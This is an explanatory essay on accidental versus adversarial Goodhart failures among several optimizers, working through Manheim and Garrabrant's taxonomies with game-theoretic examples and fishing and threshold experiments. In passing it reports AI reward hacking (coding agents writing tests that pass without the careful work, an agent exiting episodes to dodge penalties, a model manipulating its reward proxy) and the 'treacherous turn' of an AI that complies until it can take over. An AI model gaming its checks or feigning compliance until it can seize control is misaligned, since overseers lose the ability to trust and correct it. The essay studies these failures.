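# When independent optimizers become adversaries: telling accidental from adversarial Goodhart failures

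## Metrics, goals and what changes when several parties optimize at once

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistic that tracks something useful tends to stop doing so once people use the statistic for control. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. Most people know it in a later wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law matters a good deal in AI safety because training a machine-learning system largely consists of maximizing some measure.

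Most discussions of Goodhart's law are about a single optimizer. But companies, people and AI agents often share a system, such as a market, a fishery or an office, and each optimizes its own metric. Together they can break the link between those metrics and what anyone wanted. The damage can look much the same whether nobody intended or foresaw it or one party caused it at another's expense.

### One optimizer, three ways to fail

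A party's goal is what it wants from the system. Its metric, or proxy, is the measurable stand-in it optimizes in place of the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between the two to collapse. In the paper's notation, every state *s* of the system has a goal value G(s) and a metric value M(s). The party can't act on G directly, so it accepts only states where M(s) reaches a threshold *c*, which it raises to optimize harder.

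*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives a classroom example. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Learning is the goal and the question count is the metric. Students then ask questions to raise their grades, including questions that interfere with the lesson, so a high count is no longer a good sign that a student is learning.

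Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* separated four mechanisms behind such failures. Only the fourth, adversarial Goodhart, needs a second agent with a different goal.

The regressional mechanism is the simplest. Suppose the metric equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for a high metric then selects for both a high goal and lucky noise. If the goal and the noise follow independent bell curves, and the goal's variance is four times the noise's, an option that scores 10 points above average on the metric will, on average, be only 8 points above average on the goal. The highest scorer is still the best pick available, which is why Garrabrant considers this mechanism the most benign of the four, though also the hardest to avoid. But how benign it is depends on the shape of the noise. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved that with bell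 curves, and a goal that varies more than the error, selecting harder on the metric keeps raising the goal, even as the correlation between the two falls to zero among the remaining options. They also built a case where extreme errors are common and the largest errors tend to come with the smallest goal values. In that case, selecting harder on the metric drives the expected goal down to its minimum.

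Extremal failures happen because the relation between metric and goal is different at extreme values. Height helps at basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, a party fits too simple a model to ordinary cases, then optimizes into a range where the omitted terms matter. In the other, the underlying relation changes past some boundary. For example, the relation between height and wind speed is different above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule that is accurate near the ground fails higher up.

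In the causal mechanism, acting on the system breaks the relation between the metric and the goal. A planner who builds many windmills in a windy area changes the wind speed there, so the old measurements stop being a guide, even if the planner misunderstood nothing beforehand. Garrabrant's test for a causal failure is whether it goes away when the party picks among existing cases instead of intervening to produce a high metric. Garrabrant had no good AI example, but *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes one involving coding agents. Unit tests, the small programs that check other code, usually accompany careful development. An agent told to add unit tests may write ones that pass without doing the careful work that made tests a good sign.

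### What a second optimizer adds

The classroom example already involved more than one party, because the students were making choices too. When other parties make choices, a metric can fail for reasons unrelated to how hard its owner optimizes for it.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some scenarios hurts its own outcome because of what one or more other agents do. Such a failure can happen with or without malice. It can also happen without the whole system failing, as when a market keeps trading while one participant's strategy ruins that participant.

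In the simplest of Manheim's models, this can happen without anyone intending harm. Several agents push on related parts of a system. Pushing the metric serves the goal up to a threshold and harms it beyond that. No agent pushes hard enough to cross the threshold alone, but their combined push does. A joint proxy failure is a Goodhart effect of this sort, which arises from the combined actions of several parties and which none of them would have caused alone. Manheim gives the example of overfishing. Each group can see the fish in its own waters, but the population collapses when the total catch across all regions passes a threshold that nobody is monitoring.

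A careful agent can allow for other agents only up to a point, which Manheim illustrates with poker. Without betting, Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible situations for two players and more than a thousand times as many for three. Betting adds a different kind of difficulty, because a player must treat the others' bets as evidence about their cards, allow for bluffs, and choose a bet while considering how the others will interpret it. Poker is a small, closed game with fixed rules. In anything larger, an agent must simplify its picture of the other agents, often by treating them as background noise, and Manheim traces every multi-agent failure in the paper to this kind of simplification.

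The paper sorts those failures into five modes:

- Accidental steering: several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and so set off one of the single-party failures.
- Coordination failure: agents clash even though their goals are potentially compatible.
- Adversarial misalignment (the body of the paper has "adversarial optimization"): an opponent uses its model of a victim to select the cases where the victim's own model performs badly or serves the opponent's goal.
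- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent feeds the victim false evidence, such as fake reviews in a rating system, or hides true evidence.
- Goal co-option: an opponent controls the system that the victim runs on or relies on, and uses that control to change what the victim does.

Agents with identical goals can still clash. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on different driving rules. One copy learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. On the same simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. I don't think anyone would attribute these failures to an adversary.

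The last two modes involve tampering, and there is little dispute about what to call that. The dispute is over the border between the first two modes and the third, where it must be decided whether a party that pushes its own metric and damages someone else's counts as an adversary. Manheim's own examples show that this border is unclear. He classifies overfishing as accidental steering and introduces it as a "type of coordination failure", but then remarks that the groups involved are typically selfish.

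### Payoffs, equilibria and a leaderboard

Braganza, in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, argues that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. Events at several technology companies in 2026 came close to demonstrating this. According to Fortune (2026), an employee at Meta built an internal leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by how many tokens (the chunks of text that AI models process) they consumed. Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or around 700 million per worker. At Amazon, management told staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers were watching it anyway.

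DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* relays reports that developers ran AI agents on nonsense projects to stay above the company average. Each developer who does this raises the average that the others are trying to beat. LeadDev reported that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Uber have since scaled back or scrapped their leaderboards.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes game theory as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. A payoff is a number representing how good an outcome is for a player. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other players' choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

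In this invented example, two colleagues, Ana and Ben, are ranked on a token leaderboard, and each starts with a payoff of 3. Padding a token count wastes time, which lowers the padder's payoff by 1. If only one of them pads, the padder ranks higher, which moves 2 points from the other colleague to the padder. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben uses tokens as needed | Ben pads |
| --- | --- | --- |
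| Ana uses tokens as needed | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ana pads | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben doesn't pad, Ana gets 4 by padding and 3 by not padding. If Ben does pad, she gets 2 by padding and 1 by not padding. Padding is her best response in both cases, and by symmetry it is also his. So both pad, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and each gets 2 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs. Ana doesn't have to predict what Ben will do, know what he wants, or wish him harm. An observer who sees both of them pad therefore learns very little about whether either acted with foresight or hostility, since they would pad with or without them.

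In a zero-sum interaction, one side's gain is the other's loss. Rank is zero-sum here because the 2 points that one colleague gains come from the other. But nobody receives the time wasted on padding, so the game as a whole is positive-sum, meaning that some outcomes are better for both players than others. If padding took no time, a lone padder would get 5 and the other colleague 1, mutual padding would give 3 each, and the payoffs in every cell would add up to 6. No outcome would then be better for both than any other, so the two would gain nothing by agreeing to stop.

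Manheim builds the same two layers into a model of coordination failure. Agents with limited funds bid for shares of a fixed resource, which is zero-sum, then spend what remains on using their shares, which can be positive-sum. Even agents with identical goals can overspend on bidding and leave too little for the part that benefits them all.

Hammond and colleagues observe that in the vast majority of real strategic interactions, the parties' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. Conflicting interests are therefore weak grounds for an accusation, because almost everyone who shares a system has interests that conflict at least partly with the others'.

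### What an accusation would have to establish

In reward hacking, an AI system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) interprets the research on reward hacking as having one shared finding: the gap between proxy and real quality widens under optimization pressure, and it is a property of the proxy rather than of the optimizer's intent. If that is right, nobody can infer the parties' intent from the size of the damage.

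When a joint proxy failure occurs, an investigator needs to know whether one side could gain only by setting back the other's goal, or whether both would have preferred another possible outcome. The investigator also needs to know whether anyone chose an action based on how they expected the others to respond, and whether anyone's strategy worked only because another party was optimizing its own metric.

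Within a single case, the answers can differ between pairs of parties. Ana gains exactly one point by padding whether or not Ben pads, so her strategy doesn't depend on anything he is optimizing. It does depend on her managers reading the leaderboard. If they ignored it, rank would be worth nothing and padding would only waste her time. She could be only a rival to Ben and still be exploiting her employer's metric, so anyone who calls her an adversary has to specify whether they mean Ben's or her employer's.

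## Where the Goodhart taxonomies draw the line

Whether Ana counts as an adversary depends on the definition. Garrabrant and Manheim, who wrote the main taxonomies of Goodhart failures separately or together, defined "adversarial" three times, with different requirements each time.

### Three definitions

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant imagines a party that optimizes a proxy for its goal while another agent pursues a different goal, and treats the two goals as naturally opposed because they depend on the same resources. If the other agent knows which proxy the party is optimizing, it has a reason to make high proxy values coincide with its own goal, and they then stop coinciding with the party's. Garrabrant's everyday example is aspiring NBA players who lie about their height. Another example is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI does what people want only while it is too weak to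 take over.

Manheim and Garrabrant call a Goodhart effect adversarial when an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse, where the regulator is the party that selects on the metric. Their general definition doesn't require the agent's goals to be opposed to the regulator's, or the agent to know anything about the metric.

They then divide the category in two. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive by attaching a reward to its metric. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. The teacher who graded students on how many questions they asked created the same kind of incentive.

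Adversarial misalignment needs no such reward, but Manheim and Garrabrant describe it in two ways that don't quite match. They introduce it as a case where an agent has goals that the regulator doesn't know about, or isn't wary enough of, and acts independently in a way that harms the regulator's goal. Their formal definition also requires the agent to apply selection pressure knowing that the regulator will apply a different pressure based on the metric. A farmer who plants tall trees next to a planner's windmills without ever having heard of the planner's wind measurements fits the introduction but not the formal definition.

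Manheim's later paper on multi-agent failures is stricter. It requires an opponent that intentionally exploits gaps in the victim's model of how the opponent can influence the system. Some chess engines do this when they learn which openings a particular opponent plays worst. In one of the paper's formal models, the victim wants a quantity to be high and the opponent wants it to be low, but the victim sees only a noisy reading of it. The opponent can tell where the noise is greatest and favours those cases, so the reading the victim picks as the highest is high mostly because of noise.

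Other writers use "adversarial" differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments on training an AI against a reward model, which scores the AI's outputs in place of a human judge. It uses "adversarial Goodhart" to mean that the AI in training actively manipulates the proxy. The researchers didn't expect to see this in their experiments because their models weren't powerful enough, so adversarial Goodhart in this sense depends partly on capability. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* summarizes the 2018 taxonomy as separating benign proxy drift from optimization that seeks the gap between proxy and goal, but Manheim and Garrabrant's general definition doesn't require anyone to seek the gap.

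### Four criteria that can come apart

These definitions use four criteria: different goals, opposed interests, knowledge of the other party's metric, and exploitation of that metric. The criteria are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but none guarantees the rest.

Different goals are the weakest of the four. Garrabrant infers opposed goals from different ones because agents share resources, but that inference fails when there is enough for everybody. Interests can also be opposed without either side knowing about the other. If two crews fish the same stock from distant ports, every fish one crew lands is lost to the other, but neither can be gaming a metric it has never heard of.

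Knowledge doesn't imply exploitation either. Ana may know that Ben is chasing rank, but padding would benefit her just as much if he weren't. Exploitation also doesn't require opposed goals. The cobra breeders didn't object to reducing the number of cobras until someone paid them for dead ones. The equations in Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law don't set the agent's goal against the regulator's either.

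Manheim seems to have noticed early that the categories were too coarse. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a 2018 post that followed the joint paper, leaves adversarial cases for later, along with most problems involving several interacting AIs. It treats the other types as mistakes of over-optimization or understanding. This leaves no obvious place for a failure that several parties cause together without attacking one another or misunderstanding anything.

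In a September 2018 draft called *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim wrote that the joint paper had focused far too much on the relation between an agent and a regulator. The draft introduced accidental steering and coordination failure as separate modes. It defined steering as one agent changing the system in ways another did not anticipate, and called the second agent the victim, but the published definition does not include a victim.

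### Manheim's threshold model

Manheim's model of a catastrophic threshold is the clearest case of a joint failure without an adversary. Each agent *i* controls one variable, xᵢ, which is also its metric. All the agents have the same goal, which depends on the total:

- G = a + (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) while the total is at most T
- G = a − (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) once the total is above T

Here *a* is a constant and T is the threshold. In an invented example, three agents can each push their variable as high as 4, with T = 9 and *a* = 20. A total of 9 gives every agent a goal value of 29. If each agent pushes to 4, the total is 12 and the goal value falls to 8.

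The agents are collaborating, and they fail because they can't see one another's variables. If they could, any one of them would gain by cutting its own variable from 4 to 1, which would bring the total down to 9 and raise everyone's goal value from 8 to 29. In this model, publishing the total would be enough to prevent the disaster.

But few real parties share a single goal. The next example keeps the threshold and lets each party keep what it takes.

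### One act, three diagnoses

Three parties share a resource. Each picks a whole number x from 0 to 4 and earns x. If the total exceeds 9, the resource collapses and each party loses 2. The metric is x, and the goal is what a party has left after any loss.

| Case | Choices | Final earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Each party sees only its own metric | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| (b) Everyone knows everything, and all hold back | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
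| (b) Everyone knows everything, and nobody holds back | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| (c) One party also collects 5 if the resource collapses | 4, 3, 3 | 7, 1, 1 |

In case (a), the parties can't see the total. A higher x looks better to each of them, so all three pick 4. The total is 12, the resource collapses, and each ends with 2 when each could have had 3. No single party pushed the total over the limit, since it would still have been 11 if one of them had picked 3.

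In case (b), the parties know the threshold, the payoffs and each other's options. If the other two pick 3, a party that moves from 3 to 4 causes the collapse and ends with 2, so it stays at 3. If the other two pick 4, a party that also picks 4 ends with 2. Dropping to 3 wouldn't prevent the collapse and would leave it with 1. Dropping to 1 would prevent the collapse but would also leave it with 1. So there are two symmetric Nash equilibria, all at 3 and all at 4. In Manheim's model, the agent that cut back shared in the benefit, but here a party that drops to 1 to prevent the collapse loses by it while the others keep their 4s.

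This differs from Ana and Ben's dilemma, where padding was the best response to anything the other did. Here, holding back is the best response if the others hold back too, so a party's choice depends on how much it trusts them to do so. Suppose it expects each of the others, independently, to hold back by picking 3 with probability *p* and to pick 4 otherwise. If it picks 4, it gets 2 regardless. If it picks 3, it gets 3 when both of the others hold back and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2p², which exceeds 2 only if *p* is above about 0.71. A party that is 70% confident in each of the others should therefore pick 4, even though it would much prefer that everyone picked 3.

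Some equilibria are also lopsided. If the parties pick 4, 3 and 2, the total is exactly 9 and none of them gains by moving alone. But the party at 2 would earn just as much by moving to 4 and collapsing the resource, so it has no reason to prefer staying at 2. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* describes similar games in which a group must contribute enough to reach a target. Any combination that exactly meets the target is a best outcome for the group, however unfairly the contributions are divided, and there can also be an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

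In case (c), one party has a side interest that gives it 5 if the resource collapses. The other two hold at 3 because they believe everyone wants to avoid a collapse. The party with the side interest picks 4, loses 2 along with everyone else, gains its 5 and ends with 7. The others end with 1 each. Any side gain above 1 would have made 4 the better choice.

The scheme works only while the others don't know about the payment. If they knew, they could pick 3 and 2, which would keep the total at 9 even with the third party at 4. The resource would survive and the would-be saboteur would earn 4. This is close to Manheim's description of a victim whose model of the opponent's influence is incomplete.

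The damaging act in every case is picking 4. The blind parties in case (a) and the informed parties who fail in case (b) leave identical records, including their earnings from the shared resource. In case (c), one party picks 4 while the others hold at 3, which looks more suspicious, but a party that hadn't noticed the total would have done the same. The only difference is the payment of 5, which doesn't appear in any record of who took how much. An investigator who looks only at behaviour inside the shared system therefore can't tell sabotage from inattention.

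Whether a party counts as an adversary also depends on the definition. Each party pursues its own earnings, so the parties have different goals in every case. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's general definition, an investigator who treats one of the blind parties as the regulator could call the other two adversaries. Testing for opposed interests doesn't separate the cases cleanly, because every party has some interest in the others taking less, though only the one with the side payment wants the collapse. Requiring knowledge would exclude the blind parties but not the informed ones. Under Manheim's later definition, only case (c) is adversarial.

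Case (c) also fits the published wording of accidental steering, which requires only that at least one agent did not anticipate what happened. The two parties at 3 did not anticipate it. The definition allows for another agent having planned the outcome, although the label "accidental" suggests that nobody did. In the September draft, Manheim intended the modes not to overlap but admitted to being unsure whether they did.

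### Whether "adversarial" is a category at all

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the "adversarial" category in Garrabrant's scheme is too broad to be very useful. It also objects that Garrabrant defines the regressional and extremal types, and perhaps the causal type, statistically, but defines the adversarial type in terms of agents. It is hard to show that categories defined in such different terms don't overlap, or that together they cover everything.

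The critic later accepted that no single formalism may fit Goodhart's law and that "adversarial" is worth keeping, but still found the category extremely broad compared with the others and tried some ways to subdivide it. One of the examples shows how broad it is. A programmer was training an agent to navigate a room, and an episode ended without penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. Rewards were hard to earn and penalties were common, so the agent learned to walk out at once and finish with zero. The programmer had badly misspecified the incentives, but it is a stretch to say that either the programmer or the agent was working against the other.

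Manheim replied in December 2019, agreeing that the adversarial type was less clear than the others and needed more work. His main point was that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failure modes caused by misaligned goals or coordination failures. They include cases where someone delegates a task to an agent with different goals, tragedies of the commons, in which many users wear out a shared resource, and cases where one agent directly corrupts another.

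I think this reply mostly disposes of the complaint about mixed definitions.

The regressional, extremal and causal types describe how a metric diverged from a goal, while the adversarial type describes who caused the divergence, so a single failure can be both extremal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that adversarial cases can follow any of the other mechanisms. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* later matched the Goodhart types to another classification of AI safety problems. The other types fit into it, but it was unclear where the adversarial type belonged, since an adversary can exploit any difference between the proxy and the true objective.

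Manheim and Garrabrant classify altered test scores by who relies on them. If a teacher uses the scores to judge learning and also changes them, the failure is causal. If the teacher changes scores that someone else relies on, they treat it as a different case that involves an agent. The scores are equally useless in both cases. In the three-party example, the mechanism is always extremal, because the relation between x and earnings changes once the total passes 9. An investigator can be certain of this and still not know whether anyone is to blame.

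### Whether ignorance explains overfishing

Overfishing fits poorly with Manheim's view that all multi-agent failures come from oversimplified models of the other agents. Crews may fish past the limit even when they know exactly where the stock will collapse and what everyone else is catching. The informed parties who all pick 4 are in the same position, so ignorance can't explain every multi-agent failure.

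It does seem to be a large part of it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg that varied how precisely people knew a threshold. Disaster follows if the group contributes too little, the reverse of the three-party example. Each group of ten could buy up to 100 cheap poker chips at €0.10 and 100 expensive ones at €1.00, with a limit of ten of each type per player. Every chip bought paid each player €0.05, but each player lost €15 if the group fell short of the threshold. With the threshold at 150 chips, each player's equal share could be ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which cost €6.

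When players knew the threshold was 150, 80% of groups avoided the loss. When they knew only that it was between 140 and 160, none did, and wider ranges were no better. Narrowing the range to 145–155 raised the success rate to 40%. Even with a known threshold and a chance to exchange proposals and pledges beforehand, one group in five failed.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information partway through a game could help a group avoid disaster. Groups of six played ten rounds, and in the sixth round some groups learned that the threshold lay in a narrower range than they had been told. Narrowing the range to within 10% of the threshold encouraged cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably. Narrowing it to within 30% didn't have that effect.

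*Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) reports on a fishing game played by 256 fishers in four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Groups of four shared a stock of 50 fish, and each player earned about $0.14 per fish caught. In some groups, a climate event could sharply cut the stock's ability to recover if fewer than 28 fish remained. Fishers who faced this threshold caught less than those who didn't, and cooperation did not break down. The reduction was largest when they knew the event had a 50% chance of occurring in any round.

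So informed fishers don't inevitably overfish. These groups were small and their members could talk, which probably made it easier to agree to hold back. The fishers also knew where the threshold was, even when they didn't know how likely the event was. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment were unsure where the threshold was, which may be why uncertainty did so much more damage there.

The overfishing objection also limits Manheim's claim that every multi-agent failure is a single-agent failure with another cause. The claim fits the two victims in case (c) and the blind parties, each of which trusts a metric that stops working above a threshold the party can't see. It fits the informed parties that pick 4 much less well. When the others pick 4, a party earns more by picking 4 than by making any other choice, so its metric still points to its best option and it hasn't misjudged anything.

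Manheim could answer that real parties never know everything about each other, and that they reach the bad equilibrium because none can be sure the others will hold back. That may well explain how they get there, but not why they stay, because a party that is certain the others will pick 4 has even less reason to pick 3 than one that is merely worried about it. Manheim's definition of coordination failure, a clash between agents with potentially compatible goals, covers this case without any mention of ignorance. The definition is sound here, but the broader claim that incomplete models cause every such failure is too strong.

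## Checking whether interests conflict

Two parties can have opposed metrics and compatible goals, or the reverse. An investigator checking whether their interests conflict therefore needs two payoff tables, one showing how each combination of choices affects the parties' metrics and one showing how it affects their goals.

### Metrics and goals in separate tables

In a hypothetical town, two newspapers can each run plain or sensational headlines. Each paper tracks its share of the town's newspaper readers, but its owner wants a large number of readers. When both papers run plain headlines, 100,000 people read one or the other. Sensational headlines win readers from a plain rival but put some people off newspapers altogether. If only one paper uses them, the total falls to 80,000, and that paper gets 70% of the remaining readers. If both use them, the total falls to 60,000.

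| Headlines | Metric: share of readers | Goal: readers, in thousands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both plain | 50%, 50% | 50, 50 |
| First sensational, second plain | 70%, 30% | 56, 24 |
| First plain, second sensational | 30%, 70% | 24, 56 |
| Both sensational | 50%, 50% | 30, 30 |

The shares add up to 100% in every row. Game theorists treat any game with a constant total as zero-sum, since subtracting the constant doesn't change anyone's choices. A truce would bring each paper 20,000 more readers, but an editor who looked only at share would see no point in one, because each paper has 50% either way. Measured in readers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because sensational headlines gain a paper 6,000 readers whatever its rival does, yet both papers have fewer readers when both use them than when neither does.

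Positive-sum goals can have zero-sum metrics, such as rank, market share, or the audience share that language models compete for in some experiments. Goals can also conflict when their metrics do not. If two countries each count their own missiles, both counts can rise together, so the metric table shows no conflict. But if each country wants to be stronger than the other, their goals are directly opposed.

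The forum post *zero sum is a misnomer* attributes some of the confusion to calling transfers of resources zero-sum. Payoffs in game theory measure utility, or how much a player wants an outcome, and a transfer of money or power can be zero-sum in the resource without being zero-sum in utility. The fix reached in the discussion under the post is to say what is zero-sum. People who hear that politics is zero-sum may conclude that whatever hurts the other side must help theirs. They are less likely to forget that some governments are better for everyone than others if they hear that politics is zero-sum in political power.

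### Splitting a game into a common half and an opposed half

Most goal tables contain some conflict and some common interest. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, separate the two by splitting a two-player game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. If the first player gets A in some outcome and the second gets B, then:

- in the common half, both players get (A + B)/2
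- in the opposed half, the first player gets (A − B)/2 and the second gets (B − A)/2

The halves add up to the original payoffs. The split looks like this for a standard prisoner's dilemma:

| Choices | Payoffs | Common half | Opposed half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
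| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the common half, cooperating is better than defecting by 0.5 if the other player cooperates and by 1.5 if the other defects. In the opposed half, defecting is better by 2.5 in both cases. So in the full game a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector.

The split also shows how much the players lose through conflict. When both defect, the common half is 1 when it could have been 3, and the opposed half is 0, so each player has lost 2 and neither has come out ahead of the other. Players in a zero-sum game can't lose in this way, because the common half is the same in every outcome. The newspapers' common half is 50% in every row when the payoffs are shares, but it ranges from 30,000 to 50,000 when the payoffs are readers.

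*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog vendors who each choose daily between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they pick the same place, they split the customers equally. The beach is better for each vendor whatever the other does, so both go there and make $300 and $100. If the second vendor went to the airport instead, they would make $600 and $80, which is $280 more in total. But the second vendor would lose $20 by moving, so the first would have to pay the second to go.

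To set the payment, Kalai and Kalai take the best outcome in the common half, $340 each. They then adjust it by the result the vendors would reach if they played the opposed half as a separate game, which is $100 in the first vendor's favour. This gives the vendors $440 and $240, so the first pays the second $160 a day to stay away from the beach.

The calculation adds one player's payoffs to the other's, so the payoffs must be on a common scale, such as money. Kalai and Kalai also assume that the players care only about the expected amount of money and can make binding agreements with side payments. Utilities in general have no common scale because, as *zero sum is a misnomer* points out, multiplying all of one player's utilities by the same positive number leaves that player's preferences unchanged.

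Rescaling one player's payoffs can badly distort the result. If an investigator multiplies the second player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by 10, neither player has any reason to choose differently. But mutual cooperation now scores 16.5 in the common half, while the outcome in which the first player cooperates and the second defects scores 25, so the supposed common interest is for the second player to take advantage of the first.

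An investigator who can't put both goals in the same units can use a cruder test and look for an outcome that is better than another for at least one party and worse for none. Economists call this a Pareto improvement. The post suggests calling a game "completely adversarial" if no outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other. Rescaling the payoffs can't change whether a game meets this definition.

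Knowing that a game with three or more players is zero-sum tells you very little about how any two players' interests relate. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if you add a third player who loses whatever the first two gain in total. In the prisoner's dilemma, this third player would lose 6 if the others cooperated and 2 if they both defected. Customers are in roughly this position when two shops consider a price war. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, a draft by Kalai and Kalai (2010), notes that their split extends easily to more players. Their method of valuing a game doesn't, because zero-sum games with more than two players have no simple equivalent of the two-player solution.

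### Fighting over a resource and using it

In Manheim's model of resource contention, agents use up funds on zero-sum bidding that they need for positive-sum work later. Each agent's share of the resource equals its share of the total bids, but how well it meets its goal depends on what all the agents produce. Manheim's example is science, where research in every field may benefit everyone but researchers still compete for grants. The effort they put into applications leaves less for research, and sometimes the competition causes a net loss.

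Manheim doesn't quantify the waste, but economists who study contests have formulas for it. *The theory of contests*, by Corchón, surveys models in which rivals spend money to win a prize or a share of one. In a simple version, *n* identical rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each gets a share of the prize equal to its share of the total spending, as in Manheim's model, and nobody gets their spending back.

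If one rival spends *x* and the others spend X between them, that rival ends up with Vx/(x + X) − x. It should keep spending until one more unit buys only one unit's worth of extra prize, which happens when VX/(x + X)² = 1. If all the rivals spend the same amount, X is (n − 1)x, and the equation gives x = V(n − 1)/n². For a prize worth 100, this comes to:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each has left after spending |
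| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

When the prize is 100, two rivals spend 25 each, or half the prize in total, while ten rivals spend 9 each, or 90% of it. An investigator looking for one party with unusually high spending won't find it. If all ten cut their spending to 1, each would still get a tenth of the prize and would have 9 left instead of 1.

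The waste is smaller when spending has less influence on the shares. For example, if each rival's share is proportional to the square root of its spending, two rivals together waste 25% of the prize and ten waste 45%.

Suppose two research groups with 30 each compete for a fund of 100. Each spends 25 on its bid and wins 50, which leaves it with 55 for research. Together they have 110, but they would have had 160 if they had split the fund evenly without bidding.

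This calculation assumes that each group wants the money for itself. In Manheim's model, agents want high total output, so groups that are equally good at research have no reason to fight over who gets the larger share. If they fight anyway, they are probably chasing their share as a metric or haven't realized that the other group's work serves their own goal. Manheim notes that unequal ability can make things worse, because a less capable agent may win resources and use them badly.

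Rivals who value a prize differently may also find it harder to agree on a truce. If one party values the prize at 300 and the other at 100, they spend about 56 and 19 in equilibrium, and the first party gets three quarters of the prize. That leaves it about 169 ahead, more than the 150 it would get from an equal split with no spending. Corchón shows that one of two rivals will prefer the contest to an equal split whenever it values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as the other does. Both would still gain by dividing the prize 75/25 without a contest, since they would get 225 and 25 instead of about 169 and 6. So a party's refusal of an equal split doesn't prove that its goals are opposed to the other's, because it might accept a different split.

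Outsiders may also want the contest to continue. Corchón says a planner would stop a fight over monopoly rights, because the fight produces nothing useful, but might subsidize a research race.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among AI agents by first asking whether cooperation is desirable. If it is, a failure to cooperate is miscoordination when the agents have identical objectives and conflict when their objectives differ but overlap. If cooperation is undesirable and the agents cooperate anyway, the failure is collusion, as when competing sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense. The scheme has no category for a failure to cooperate between agents with completely opposed objectives, because neither could gain without the other losing.

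Agents have identical objectives only if they want the same outcome. Two agents who each want the same prize for themselves have symmetric objectives instead. Identical objectives are rare among people, since even teammates who all want to win may care who scores, but they are easier to give to AI agents. Hammond and colleagues use the two driving models that failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles as their example of miscoordination. They expect miscoordination to become less common as AI agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. More capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse, because there the agents' own objectives are at odds with the desired outcome.

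They use "conflict" for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that leaves room for a Pareto improvement. This doesn't require hostility, so it includes depleted fisheries as well as wars and lawsuits. In the three-party example, the informed parties who all pick 4 are in conflict by this definition.

However, the definition excludes successful betrayal, which most people would call conflict. If one player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. Every other outcome gives the defector less than 5, so none is a Pareto improvement. The definition therefore counts mutual defection as a conflict but not betrayal, so an investigator looking for an adversary can't rely on it.

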